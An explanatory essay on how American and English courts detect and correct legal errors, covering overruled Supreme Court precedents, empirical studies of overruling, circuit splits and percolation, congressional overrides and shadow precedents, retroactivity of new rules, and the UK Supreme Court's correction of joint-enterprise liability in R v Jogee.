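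The Justices' decisions seem to match what they say here. Spriggs and Hansford (2002), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, followed 5,971 decisions that the Court made between 1946 and 1995 and estimated each one's risk of being overruled in any given year. The risk was 48.2 percent lower for precedents about statutes than for precedents about the Constitution.

Brandeis's maxim is most convincing for rules that people mainly need to know in advance, such as a filing deadline or the formalities of a valid will. Once everyone has adapted, a slightly worse rule does little harm. The maxim is much less convincing when the people a rule harms cannot adapt to it. A defendant, for example, cannot plan around a rule that lets ten of twelve jurors convict him.

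The maxim also assumes that legislatures will correct the courts' mistakes. England's experience casts doubt on that, because its highest court eventually concluded that it had to correct some of its own mistakes, even though Parliament could correct any of them by an ordinary vote. In *London Street Tramways* (1898), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held itself bound by its own past decisions. Brandeis thought this reasonable for England, since Parliament could promptly correct any judicial error, constitutional or not. But in July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, read out a Practice Statement announcing that the Lords would in future depart from a past decision "when it appears right to do so". The Lords reasoned that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice in a particular case and hold back the development of the law. They promised to bear in mind the danger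 of upsetting contracts, property and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

### How wrong is wrong enough?

*Wrong Enough to Fix* (Schietzelt, 2023) describes two very different ways the U.S. Supreme Court has overruled precedents over the last century. Some opinions explain little beyond why the old decision was wrong, while others discuss harm, legitimacy and reliance at length. Justice Brett Kavanaugh considers whether the precedent is "grievously or egregiously wrong", whether it has done serious damage, and whether overruling it would unduly upset the expectations of people who relied on it. Justice Clarence Thomas would overrule a "demonstrably erroneous" precedent without weighing harm or reliance, because he thinks stare decisis otherwise puts the mistake above the Constitution's text.

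Thomas's phrase echoes the law professor Caleb Nelson's article *Stare Decisis and Demonstrably Erroneous Precedents* (2001). Nelson notes that legal texts are often vague and leave judges several permissible readings. He argues that if an earlier court picked one of these, later judges should stick with it even if they would have picked another, because some court had to choose. If the earlier court picked a reading that the text does not permit, later judges should overrule it. People object that this would make the law swing back and forth with each new appointment. Nelson answers that judges of different outlooks should mostly be able to recognize an impermissible reading, so the law should settle on the permissible ones.

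Randy Kozel, another law professor, doubts that judges agree that much. In *Settled Versus Right* (2017) he argues that precedent is valuable because judges will keep reading the Constitution by different methods. A judge who looks for the original meaning may see an obvious error where a colleague who gives more weight to later practice sees none. If judges may discard any precedent that looks plainly wrong by their own method, precedent does not bind them in the cases where it is most needed. Kozel would therefore have judges set aside how wrong or harmful a precedent seems and ask questions they can answer whatever their method, such as whether the rule is workable, whether its factual premises still hold and who has relied on it.

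### Three overrulings

The Court took three years to correct one decision, four to correct another and forty-eight to correct a third.

In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a Pennsylvania school could expel two Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag. The ruling soon led to mob attacks on Witnesses in many towns and to more expulsions. In 1942 Justices Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy, who had voted with the majority, wrote in a different case that they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong. A federal court in West Virginia then declined to follow *Gobitis* because it no longer had the support of most of the Justices who had decided it and were still on the bench. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the West Virginia court's ruling by six votes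 to three and overruled *Gobitis*.

The arguments had changed too. In *Gobitis*, the Court had considered whether religious believers deserved an exemption from a valid rule, and had left the answer to legislatures. In *Barnette*, Justice Robert Jackson asked whether the government could make anyone profess a belief, and wrote that the Bill of Rights did not leave that question to legislatures. Jackson and Wiley Rutledge were new to the Court. They and Harlan Stone, the lone dissenter of 1940, had only three votes, so the outcome depended on the three Justices who had changed their minds.

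The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) after its membership changed, though no justice had changed their mind. *Booth* had barred prosecutors in death penalty cases, by a five-to-four vote, from telling the sentencing jury about the victim's character and the family's grief. *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989) extended the ban, also by five to four, and the fifth vote came from Byron White, who had dissented in *Booth* but felt bound by it. By 1991 Lewis Powell and William Brennan, both from the *Booth* majority, had retired. Their successors, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, joined the four *Booth* dissenters to overrule both decisions by six to three.

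Chief Justice William Rehnquist noted that the two precedents had been decided "by the narrowest of margins", and he thought lower courts had struggled to apply them. But the facts about victims and juries had not changed since 1987, and the arguments were mostly the same. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that it took "little real detective work" to see that only the Court's personnel had changed. If a mistake is a decision that a court would not repeat after learning something new, it is hard to say that the Court was correcting one here.

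The slowest correction came in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), where the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not convict anyone of a serious crime without a unanimous jury. Evangelisto Ramos was serving life without parole after a ten-to-two verdict, which 48 states would not have accepted. Louisiana had adopted non-unanimous verdicts at a convention in 1898, where one committee chairman said the aim was to "establish the supremacy of the white race". The delegates expected the rule to keep a few Black jurors from affecting the outcome. Oregon's similar rule dated from the 1930s and the rise of the Ku Klux Klan.

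The Court had upheld both states' rules in 1972, in *Apodaca v. Oregon* and a companion case, although five of the nine Justices believed the Sixth Amendment requires unanimity. Four of the five dissented. The fifth, Lewis Powell, cast the deciding vote to uphold the rules because he thought the requirement bound the federal government but not the states, a theory the Court had already rejected. Some later opinions called *Apodaca* "unusual" and an "exception", while others still described unanimity as essential.

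Very little of what discredited *Apodaca* was new. The four dissenters had made the main legal argument in 1972, and the record of the 1898 convention was public. By 2020, however, courts in both states had acknowledged the racial motive, the Justices had rejected Powell's theory many more times, and Louisiana had abandoned the rule for crimes committed from 2019 on. Nobody from the 1972 Court was still serving. The delay left defendants convicted under the rule in those 48 years with an uncertain claim to benefit from its end.

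Nelson's position works well on *Ramos*, where the dissenters relied mainly on precedent and hardly defended *Apodaca* as a reading of the Constitution. It does not help with *Booth*, because the Justices on each side thought the other side plainly wrong. The same thing happened in 2022, when the U.S. Supreme Court called *Roe* "egregiously wrong from the start" over three dissents. Kozel's approach would probably have saved *Booth*, as he wants precedent to do, but it has trouble with *Gobitis*. Few people had planned around that rule, so reliance would not have protected it, though schools could apply it easily and the main reason to overrule it was that it was wrong.

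Kozel's questions are also less neutral than they look. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *Ramos* treated the states' reliance on *Apodaca* as modest, since it meant retrying some defendants in two states. The dissenters saw "enormous reliance interests" in the same facts, as Verdict's *Justice Kagan's Unusual and Dubious Approach to Reliance Interests* (2021) recounts. *In Search of Lost Reliance* (2026) argues that the Court's handling of reliance often lacks clear and manageable standards. Still, judges can use evidence to argue about who has relied on a rule, whereas disagreements about whether an error is egregious are usually settled by a vote.

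### Dissents as early warnings

In all three cases, a dissenting judge had written down the objection on the day of the decision. A dissent takes very little work to produce, comes from a judge who heard the same arguments, and stays on the record where later lawyers can find it. The Court overruled *Plessy* 58 years after Harlan's dissent. It overruled *Gillespie* and *Burnet* together in 1938, only six years after Brandeis, Stone and two others dissented in *Burnet*.

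A divided vote weakly predicts that a precedent will be overruled. Spriggs and Hansford found that a precedent decided by a bare majority ran a 53.6 percent higher risk of being overruled in any year, and a unanimous one a 46.9 percent lower risk. Each separate concurring opinion, in which a judge agrees with the result but adds other reasons, raised the risk by 22.4 percent. But the risk for an average precedent in its twenty-fifth year was only 0.0356 percent, and raising that by half still leaves it near 0.05 percent. Almost all dissents remain dissents, so a later court can learn from a dissent what the objection was, but not whether the decision was a mistake. A count of dissenters can also mislead, since *Gobitis* was overruled despite its lopsided vote.

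### Narrowing without overruling

Courts often leave a precedent in place but narrow it. A judge can "distinguish" the precedent by finding a difference between the old case and the new one that means the old rule doesn't apply.

The Court did this to *Gillespie* before overruling it. In 1931 it let the federal government tax a company that leased oil land from Texas, reasoning that under Texas law the company owned the oil while it was still underground. A year later, in *Burnet*, the Oklahoma company escaped tax because its lease did not amount to a sale. The majority said it would apply *Gillespie* "strictly and only" in closely similar circumstances. Stone dissented, arguing that the two leases differed only in form. Both companies sold oil from public land for private profit.

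Narrowing a precedent warns people before the rule disappears, as the unions learned in *Janus*. It also lets judges limit the damage when they lack the votes to overrule or are unwilling to do so. In the meantime, the law contains distinctions that nobody would have chosen, and lower courts must keep applying what remains of the old rule, which is sometimes very little. *Casey* kept what it called the central holding of *Roe* but replaced *Roe*'s rules with a looser test and overruled two later decisions that had applied them, as Powe points out. The 1935 precedent on independent agencies that fell in *Trump v. Slaughter* had been unanimous, but from 2010 to 2024 the Court confined it and rejected its reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

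Narrowing was the strongest predictor that Spriggs and Hansford compared. Each time the Court distinguished, limited, questioned or criticized a precedent, the yearly risk of overruling rose by 57.4 percent. They also estimated the chance that hypothetical precedents would survive fifty years. For an average precedent from the 1940s, it was 97.1 percent. For a constitutional precedent decided by a bare majority, it was 77.9 percent if the Court moved as far as possible from it ideologically, and 19.6 percent if the Court's ideology stayed the same but it treated the precedent negatively every five years. Following a precedent with approval gave it no detectable protection.

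They conclude that legal norms constrain the Justices more than their policy preferences drive them. That may overstate the role of legal norms. The Justices who gradually weaken a precedent are often the ones who dislike it, so some of the effect attributed to legal treatment in the model may come from preferences acted on over several cases.

### What the averages leave out

According to Pew, the decisions that the Court overturned had stood for about 29 years on average. For those overturned in the latest twenty terms, the average was about 38 years. Even so, 57 percent of all overturned decisions lasted 25 years or less. Seventy-one decisions lasted a decade or less, and ten lasted at least a century.

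*The Strength of Precedent is in the Justices' Actions, Not Words*, a 2018 post on the legal data blog Empirical SCOTUS, gives a median of 18 years between a decision and its overruling. This differs from Pew's figure mostly because Pew's is a mean, which very old precedents pull up. For example, five precedents that lasted 2, 8, 18, 30 and 87 years have a median of 18 but a mean of 29. Pew's breakdown implies a median below 25. The two sources also count different decisions. The blog counted 322 up to 2018, including some that the Court overturned only by implication and a few that it reheard and reversed within the same year. Pew's breakdown covers 292 up to the 2024 term and relies on the Library of Congress, which counts a decision as overruled only if a majority says so or uses "functionally equivalent" words.

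Neither number measures how long a bad precedent lasts, because both cover only overruled precedents and leave out mistakes the Court has never corrected. *Apodaca*, for example, was missing from every list of overruled precedents until April 2020, though it had stood for 48 years. Spriggs and Hansford avoided part of the problem by including decisions that were still standing. Of their 5,971 decisions, the Court had overruled 97 by 1995. Some of the other 5,874 were surely mistakes, but nobody knows how many, so mistaken precedents must last longer than 29 years on average, by an amount nobody can calculate.

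The rise to 38 years does not prove that the Court has become slower, because a young court has no old precedents to overturn and its stock of precedents has been ageing ever since. Nor has overruling become more common. The rate was 2.1 percent of rulings in the 1965 to 1984 terms and 1.4 percent in the 2005 to 2024 terms. Jonathan Adler and Adam Feldman, who are studying the Court's record under Chief Justice John Roberts, also find no increase in frequency. Adler writes in Reason's *Analyzing the Roberts Court Treatment of Precedent* (2026) that the direction has changed. When Kennedy held the deciding vote, the Court overturned some precedents that liberals disliked and some that conservatives disliked. Since he left, almost all the precedents it has overturned have been ones that conservatives disliked, a pattern that looks more like *Payne* than *Barnette*.

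Most of these counts miss quiet overrulings, which Feldman discussed with Rascoe (2026) in *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent*. He and Adler offer *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) as a possible recent example. In that case, the Court changed its framework for judging claims of racial gerrymandering, the drawing of voting districts by race, so thoroughly that it arguably overruled the old approach "in all but name".

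## What happens when courts disagree with one another?

Overruling changes the Supreme Court's own rules, but most rulings on federal law come from the appeals courts. Judges in one regional circuit may be persuaded by another circuit's rulings but don't have to follow them. A federal statute can therefore mean one thing in Kansas City, Kansas, and another in Kansas City, Missouri, which belong to different circuits.

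### One kind of theft, two answers

Hackers obtained customers' driver's license numbers from an insurance company, and some of the numbers appeared on the dark web. The customers sued in federal court, which hears such a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four nearby states, ruled that the theft alone was not a concrete injury. But customers whose numbers had appeared on the dark web could sue, because this exposure resembles the old legal wrong of publicizing someone's private affairs. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case two years earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service. So a person whose number is on the dark web can ask a federal judge for compensation in Richmond but not in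 Chicago, although the same federal privacy statute applies in both cities.

Most circuit splits start with an ambiguous statute. In a substantial minority, judges create the split unknowingly because panels in different circuits are working on the same question at the same time, as Shauku recounts in *Twelve Sisters* (2018), a dissertation on circuit splits. Judges who know they would be creating a split tend to hesitate. *Uncompelling Uniformity* describes a Tenth Circuit panel that answered a question from the plain words of a statute, then gave its reluctance to create a split as a further reason for its answer.

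Once two circuits have ruled differently, the law of the circuit binds each one's later panels to its own ruling. A later panel in Chicago could not adopt the Virginia ruling even if it found that ruling more persuasive. These positions can last for decades. The D.C. Circuit in 1976 and the Sixth Circuit in 1991 accepted the Justice Department's reading of a law that lets struggling newspapers cooperate without breaking antitrust rules. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, rejected that reading in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2026.

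### How a split ends

The Supreme Court can end a split, as it did in *Bostock*. A circuit can also reverse itself. In 1998 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that employers could not require workers to take discrimination claims to private arbitration. In 2003 the full court adopted the other circuits' position, acknowledging that it had been the outlier and that the panel had misread a Supreme Court precedent. Or Congress can rewrite the statute, as it did after judges had disagreed for twelve years about how long defendants have to move a lawsuit from state to federal court.

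En banc rehearing can resolve a circuit split when only one circuit disagrees with the others. When four circuits disagree with five, no single court can end the split, and a court that switches sides may widen it, as the Second Circuit did when it overruled *Simonton*. Rehearing also takes a lot of work. *Iron-ing out Circuit Splits* proposes wider use of a simpler method, the Irons procedure. A panel that wants to overrule a precedent circulates its draft to the court's other judges and, if they approve, overrules the precedent without a new hearing.

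Congress pays less attention to the appeals courts than to the Supreme Court. By one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, Congress passed laws in response to 65 appeals court decisions between 1990 and 1998, and some of those laws endorsed the rulings. Over roughly the same years, it overrode 104 Supreme Court decisions interpreting statutes.

### How many stay open

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed 97 splits among the federal appeals courts that had emerged or widened in 2025 and were still open. Those courts publish 3,420 opinions a year, while the Supreme Court hears argument in 68 cases. The list includes a split only if the subject interests Congress and the court acknowledges the disagreement in its controlling opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Courts of Appeals* (2025) listed 84 for the year before, but because the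 lists are selective, the increase may mean little.

The Supreme Court could not resolve every conflict between lower courts even if it tried. About half its docket consists of such conflicts, according to *Which Splits?*, a study of the reasons the Court has given for taking cases since 1925. Other counts range from about 30 to 70 percent, depending largely on how explicitly the Court must mention the conflict for a case to count. At 68 cases a term, that is roughly 20 to 48 conflicts a year.

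Most earlier research on circuit splits started from cases that the Supreme Court had taken or refused, so it missed the splits that nobody brought to the Court. Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, instead collected splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and traced every circuit and appeals case involved. The Supreme Court resolved a third of them, usually within three years. The other two thirds kept producing litigation, and the Court became no more likely to resolve a split as time passed or as more circuits ruled. A split that the Court has not resolved after several years will probably remain unresolved.

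The Court was more likely to act when several circuits were disagreeing at once and the disagreement was spreading, when judges had dissented, or when the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Justices, asked for review. It was also about 31 percent more likely to resolve a split about economic activity than one about criminal procedure, according to the account of Beim and Rader's work in *Which Splits?*. Yet criminal law is the largest group on the list for 2025, with 28 of the 97.

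### Is the delay useful?

Some judges think a period of disagreement is good for the law, because the final answer is better when several courts have worked on the question first. They call this percolation. Several panels will probably think of more arguments than one panel would. They will also see the question in different factual settings, so the Justices are less likely to build a national rule around the oddities of a single case. And if circuits adopt different rules, the Justices can look at how each has worked.

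Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this last kind of argument in *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012). Her colleagues worried that requiring judges to screen more eyewitness identifications before trial would burden the courts. She replied that four circuits already had the rule and that there had been "no flood of claims".

The Supreme Court has shaped procedure to protect percolation, as Coenen and Davis (2021) recount in *Percolation's Value*. Sergio Mendoza, a Filipino veteran of the Second World War, applied for US citizenship using a constitutional argument that had already succeeded against the government in a case brought by other veterans. The lower courts ruled that the government could not contest the point again. In 1984 the Supreme Court let it do so, partly because the Justices wanted several appeals courts to explore a difficult question before taking it up themselves.

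J. Clifford Wallace, a Ninth Circuit judge who defended circuit conflict, proposed weighing it with a formula in 1983:

V = Q − (D + U)

V is the value of a conflict between courts, Q is how much it improves the final rule, D is the harm from delay, and U is the harm from uncertainty. The formula assumes that a final rule eventually arrives. If it doesn't, the country suffers the delay and uncertainty without getting a better rule.

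Shauku tried to find out which side of the formula is larger by studying 151 circuit splits in four fields: search and seizure, employment discrimination, labor law and securities law. Appeals court opinions from 1998 to 2010 mentioned all of them, though more than half had begun earlier. By the end of 2015, only 46 had ended. The Supreme Court resolved 39, Congress resolved one, and six ended because the circuits came to agree. The other 105 had lasted 20 years on average. The oldest began in 1962, when the Ninth Circuit and seven others disagreed over whether an ordinary rule of contract law applies fully to union agreements.

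Shauku could not measure the harm caused by the delay, but every open split affected the rights or duties of individuals. In 86 of them, a federal agency had to apply the disputed rule, so it had to choose between treating people differently from region to region and disregarding some of the courts. Shauku judged 69 percent of the open splits legally significant, meaning that the answer could decide a case or would systematically favor one kind of litigant.

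To look for benefits, Shauku examined the 46 splits that had ended for signs that courts were learning from their disagreements.

| If courts were learning, one would expect that | Result |
|---|---|
| Splits end after two to six years, long enough to learn but not to drift | 6 of 46 did; 17 ended sooner and 23 later |
| Three to seven circuits rule before the end | True of 31 of 46 |
| The circuit that broke ranks usually wins | It won 52 percent of the time |
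| Circuits with the most experience in the field usually win | The top three won 64, 57 and 47 percent of the time |
| The side with more circuits usually wins | It won 48 percent of the time |
| The Justices' politics matter less after a long wait | No sign of this in 30 decisions with a clear liberal or conservative side |

Only the second expectation held up. Even with a wider window of eighteen months to ten years, about a third of the endings came too early and nearly a third came too late.

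These tests are weaker evidence against learning than they look. Forty-six resolved splits in four fields are too few to reveal a modest effect, and Shauku cautions against extending the figures to splits in general. Two of the tests are also hard to pass together, because a circuit that breaks with the others often starts out in the minority, and if such circuits usually won, the majority usually would not. And Justices who read every opinion carefully might side with the majority only half the time because they were weighing reasons, not counting circuits.

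Shauku looked at who won and when, but not at whether the final rule was better. Tiberi, a legal scholar, had tried to measure quality in 1993. According to Shauku, Tiberi found that commentators received percolated decisions no better than others, and that Congress was no less likely to override them.

The finding that most splits stay open is better supported, since Beim and Rader found nearly the same rate in a different sample. The law professor Arthur Hellman was less worried about open splits in the 1990s. He followed 201 conflicts that the Supreme Court had declined to resolve and found that 63 had ended on their own, while at most 50 of the rest had features that made them hard to tolerate. Shauku counted only splits still coming up in court, so the study leaves out any that had ended on their own.

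### Could the Justices learn faster?

Coenen and Davis, both law professors, accept that lower courts produce useful information but doubt that the Justices need to wait for it. Once the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case, outside groups that are not parties to it file written arguments called amicus briefs. They do this in 98 percent of cases and file about 800 briefs a term. The briefs contain plenty of arguments and describe situations that the new rule would affect. Comparing circuits is a poor experiment, because regions differ in many ways besides their legal rules. Sotomayor cited the four circuits' rulings in *Perry* but gave no figures on how many claims those circuits had received.

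Coenen and Davis conclude that waiting is worthwhile only for some questions. The case for it is strongest on court procedure, where judges know things that nobody else does. For such questions they suggest a shortcut in which the Supreme Court takes the case and then formally asks the lower courts for their views.

Waiting also harms the people whose cases the courts learn from. In 1983 the Court declined to hear *Gilliard v. Mississippi*, a death penalty case about how prosecutors chose juries. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that most of the Court suspected a constitutional violation, and that prisoners would be put to death while the Justices waited for other courts to experiment. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Court ruled that prosecutors could not strike jurors because of their race. William Rehnquist, who became Chief Justice that year, thought percolation made "a virtue of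 necessity". Like Brandeis, he thought many questions had no obviously correct answer and mainly needed a definitive one.

There are good replies to Coenen and Davis. A brief predicts what a rule will do, while a court that has applied the rule can report its actual effects. A survey of judges' opinions would not provide that evidence. Briefs also tend to come from organizations that can afford to write them, whereas a lower court hears from whoever has a case.

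Allowing circuits to disagree also limits how far a mistake can spread, whether or not the Justices learn anything from the disagreement. In *Mast, Foos & Co. v. Stover* (1900), the Supreme Court warned that if every circuit had to follow the first to rule, one court's mistake could spread "until the whole country was tied down to an unsound principle". Shauku disagrees, arguing that containing an error makes sense only if there is a right answer, and that the statutes that divide judges are often too vague to have one. But a rule can turn out to work badly even if the statute's wording allowed it, and it does less harm if it covers only three states.

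Patent law largely lost the protection that circuit splits provide when Congress sent nearly all patent appeals to a single court, the Federal Circuit. Congress did this because the Supreme Court was not keeping patent law uniform. Some scholars now complain that patent doctrine has become rigid and that interest groups have too much influence on it, and they want other circuits to hear patent cases again.

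### A warning that nobody has to answer

A split is a useful sign of error even if percolation does little to improve the final answer. If the question has a right answer, at least one side must be wrong, as with two judges who grant asylum at very different rates. A circuit's mistake also affects everyone in its region. Splits are easy to spot because judges usually point out the disagreement in their own opinions, and disagreement among several evaluators testing the same AI system could reveal errors in much the same way. Coenen and Davis themselves think that disagreement below probably helps the Supreme Court see which questions deserve its attention.

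A split does not show which side is wrong. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that every other appeals court had rejected the Sixth Circuit's reading of a law on speedy trials. But the majority can be mistaken. In the 1990s a Ninth Circuit panel created a split by holding that police conduct a "search" when they point a heat-sensing camera at a house. On rehearing in 1999 the panel withdrew its decision and joined four other circuits, which had held that this was not a search. Two years later, in *Kyllo v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that all five were wrong. By joining the others, the panel had adopted the wrong rule and ended a disagreement that was a visible sign of a possible mistake. Courts that avoid splits for the sake of harmony run the same risk.

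When a split appears, no one has to resolve it. In 1890 the Supreme Court had to hear every case within its jurisdiction and had over 1,800 on its docket. Congress created the appeals courts the next year, and in 1925 it let the Justices choose most of their cases. Some Justices have treated the 1925 law as a bargain in which the Court gained this freedom in return for keeping federal law uniform, but no one can enforce that bargain. The Court resolved virtually all splits until at least the 1950s, according to Shauku. Today four of the nine Justices must vote to hear a case, and the Court rarely explains a refusal. Under its rules, the conflict should be on an "important matter", and the Justices decide what is important. Byron White, who sat on the Court until 1993, was known for dissenting whenever his colleagues declined to hear a split.

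*Which Splits?* proposes that appeals courts certify conflicts about the meaning of statutes to the Supreme Court, which would have to decide them. The study found that the Court's work on conflicts, which is mostly about statutes, changes little when new Justices arrive, while its choice of constitutional questions changes a good deal. Deciding more statutory conflicts might therefore make the Court look less political. But the 97 splits on the list for 2025 would take the Justices nearly a term and a half, even if they heard nothing else.

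## How does a correction take effect?

After a court announces a better rule, other judges still have to learn of it and apply it, and someone has to decide what happens to people who lost under the old one.

### When lawmakers correct the courts

A legislative override is a statute that changes a rule a court laid down. Congress can override any court's reading of a statute, and judges sometimes ask it to. In her dissent in *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), a workplace harassment case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg urged Congress to undo the majority's decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that appeals courts also write opinions suggesting that Congress "revisit" or "clarify" a statute.

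Congress overrode 276 Supreme Court decisions between 1967 and 2011, including 104 in the 1990s, according to Christiansen and Eskridge's *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014). They called the 1990s a golden age of overrides and found that overrides had declined since 1999.

The law professor Richard Hasen had reported an earlier and steeper fall. He counted about twelve overrides in each two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 in the 1990s and 2.8 after 2000. His 1990s figure comes to about 29 overrides for the decade, less than a third of Christiansen and Eskridge's later count, so the result depends heavily on where researchers look and what they count as an override. All three scholars attributed the decline to partisan polarization, according to SCOTUSblog. Hasen thought the change might be permanent, while Christiansen and Eskridge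 expected interest groups, agencies and the states to press Congress to update old statutes. Neither study covers the years after 2012.

Some overrides correct a court's misreading of a statute, but others change a statute that the Court read correctly and that Congress or an agency no longer liked. Using data from 1946 to 1990, *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* found that Congress was more likely to override a decision the further it lay from the views of the legislators whose votes mattered most. Federal agencies took part in about 70 percent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and when they did, Congress sided with them three times out of four.

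### Precedents that outlive their override

Lower courts soon cite a precedent much less if the Supreme Court overrules it, but they keep citing it almost as often if Congress overrides it. *After the Override* (Broughman and Widiss, 2017) calls overridden decisions that courts still cite "shadow precedents".

One of them concerns Title VII, the statute Zarda sued under. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that an employer who treated pregnancy worse than other conditions was not discriminating because of sex. Congress rejected that result in 1978 by amending Title VII to say that sex discrimination includes discrimination over "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". Because the amendment mentions only pregnancy and related conditions, some lower courts kept applying the reasoning of the 1976 decision to other kinds of sex discrimination.

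To find out how common this is, *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* compared citations to decisions the Court had overruled, decisions Congress had overridden, and a control group. Courts cite almost every decision less as it ages. Citations to overruled decisions dropped rapidly, but citations to overridden ones declined only about as fast as the control group's. Ten years after an override, courts still widely cited most of the overridden decisions as controlling.

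Some citations to overridden decisions are legitimate, because an override may replace only part of a decision. But the pattern held when Broughman and Widiss looked only at the specific proposition that Congress had replaced. If judges were resisting Congress, one would expect them to keep citing the decisions that Congress had condemned as wrong more than the others. Instead, citations to those decisions fell faster than citations to decisions that Congress had only updated or clarified. Broughman and Widiss therefore suspect that judges often do not know about an override or cannot tell how far it goes.

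When the Supreme Court overrules a case, it names the case in its opinion. A statute that overrides a decision usually contains only new wording, so lawyers have to work out which decisions it displaces. Widiss has proposed a clear rule that an overridden interpretation no longer binds lower courts, which would at least let them reconsider the question.

### Who gets the benefit of the new rule?

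American courts presume that a new statute governs only what people do after it passes. But when a court corrects its own reading of a law, it is supposed to be stating what the law always meant. This distinction decided *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994), a suit by two Black garage mechanics whose employer had fired them in 1986. In 1989 the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading of the civil rights statute they relied on, and in 1991 Congress passed a law overriding that reading. The mechanics still lost on this point because the Court's narrow reading applied to their 1986 firings and the new law did not.

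Courts almost never reopen every case decided under a mistaken rule, even though, taken literally, the theory that a court only declares what the law always was would require it. Instead, they choose among several limits on how far back a correction applies.

When the US Supreme Court changes a rule, the new rule applies to every case that is still open. *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987) involved a Black defendant whose appeal was pending when the Court decided *Batson*, which barred prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race. For two decades the Court had decided separately for each new rule whether it covered earlier cases, weighing how far police and trial courts had relied on the old law. In *Griffith* it ruled that a new rule for criminal trials applies to everyone whose appeals are not yet finished, because it is unfair to give one defendant the benefit and refuse it to others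 in the same position. *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) did much the same for civil cases. Virginia had taxed the pensions of federal retirees while exempting those of state employees, and the Court held that the state could not limit a ruling against such taxes to future years.

Prisoners whose appeals have ended benefit much less from a correction. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021) the Supreme Court refused to let them use *Ramos*, the 2020 decision requiring unanimous juries, to challenge old convictions in federal court. States may still apply *Ramos* to old convictions. In 2022 Oregon's highest court did so and Louisiana's declined, so two prisoners convicted by ten-to-two votes could now have quite different prospects depending on the state.

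The European Court of Justice has sometimes limited a ruling mostly to the future. Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant for the Belgian airline Sabena, wanted the same pay as the men who did her job. In *Defrenne v. Sabena* (1976) the court held that workers could enforce the European treaty's guarantee of equal pay in their national courts. The British and Irish governments had warned about the cost of back pay. The court decided that only workers who had already started a claim could seek back pay for periods before the judgment.

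Canadian courts can delay a correction. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada found that almost a century of Manitoba's statutes were invalid because the province had passed them only in English. Striking them down at once would have left Manitoba with hardly any laws, so the court kept them in force while the province translated them. Judges later used this remedy, called a suspended declaration of invalidity, in less desperate situations. When the court struck down the ban on assisted dying in *Carter v. Canada* (2015), it gave Parliament twelve months to write a new law and later added four more. A suspension leaves people living under a rule that the court has already found unconstitutional, and since 2020 the court has required governments to justify one.

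### A wrong turn that lasted thirty years

In English law, someone who helps or encourages a crime is guilty of the same crime as the person who commits it. For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the prosecution had to prove that the helper meant to help with that crime. In an 1831 case, two men went out at night to steal apples and one badly injured a watchman. The judge told the jury that the other thief was guilty of the attack only if the two had set out with a common purpose of resisting capture with extreme violence. By the same logic, a man who joined in a beating without intending serious harm was guilty of manslaughter if a companion killed the victim, but not of murder, which carries an automatic life sentence.

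*Chan Wing-Siu v. The Queen* (1985) changed this. The case came from Hong Kong to the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Three men with knives went to a flat to get money from a man who lived there, and he was stabbed to death. The judges could have upheld the murder convictions on the ground that the plan included using the knives if he resisted, but they announced a wider principle. If two people set out to commit one crime and one of them commits a second, the other is guilty of the second if he foresaw that it might happen, even if he never intended it.

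The English Court of Appeal nearly corrected the error by accident. In two cases soon afterwards, Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, wrote that a helper must have at least a tacit understanding with the killer that violence would be used if necessary. John Smith, a leading professor of criminal law, pointed out that the Privy Council had not required this. Lord Lane accepted the criticism and adopted the Privy Council's harsher rule, restoring the error by following precedent carefully.

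In *Powell and English*, decided in the late 1990s, the House of Lords endorsed the rule. Its judges recognized that the rule was anomalous. A person who fatally stabs someone is guilty of murder only if he intends to kill or cause serious harm, but his companion could be guilty merely for foreseeing that the stabber might do so. The judges accepted this because they thought the need to control gangs mattered more. Lord Mustill was uneasy but agreed for the sake of clarity.

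Ameen Jogee's case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2015. In 2011 he and a friend, Mohammed Hirsi, went to a woman's house in Leicester. Jogee stood outside with a bottle, shouting encouragement, while Hirsi stabbed the woman's boyfriend to death inside. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realized that Hirsi might use the knife to cause serious harm, and the jury convicted him.

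Hughes and Toulson (2016), in *R v Jogee*, wrote for all five Justices that the law had taken a wrong turn. Foresight can be strong evidence that someone intended to help, but it is not the same as intent. The court changed the rule because it had read more of the old cases than its predecessors, not because circumstances had changed. The Privy Council's 1985 judgment had discussed only two English decisions and included two sentences on policy, and neither it nor the Lords had asked why manslaughter, which can also bring a life sentence, was not enough. The Justices added that the rule continued to cause difficulty for trial judges and led to large numbers of appeals. The prosecution argued that after thirty years any change was a matter for Parliament, but the court replied that judges had made the rule and should correct it.

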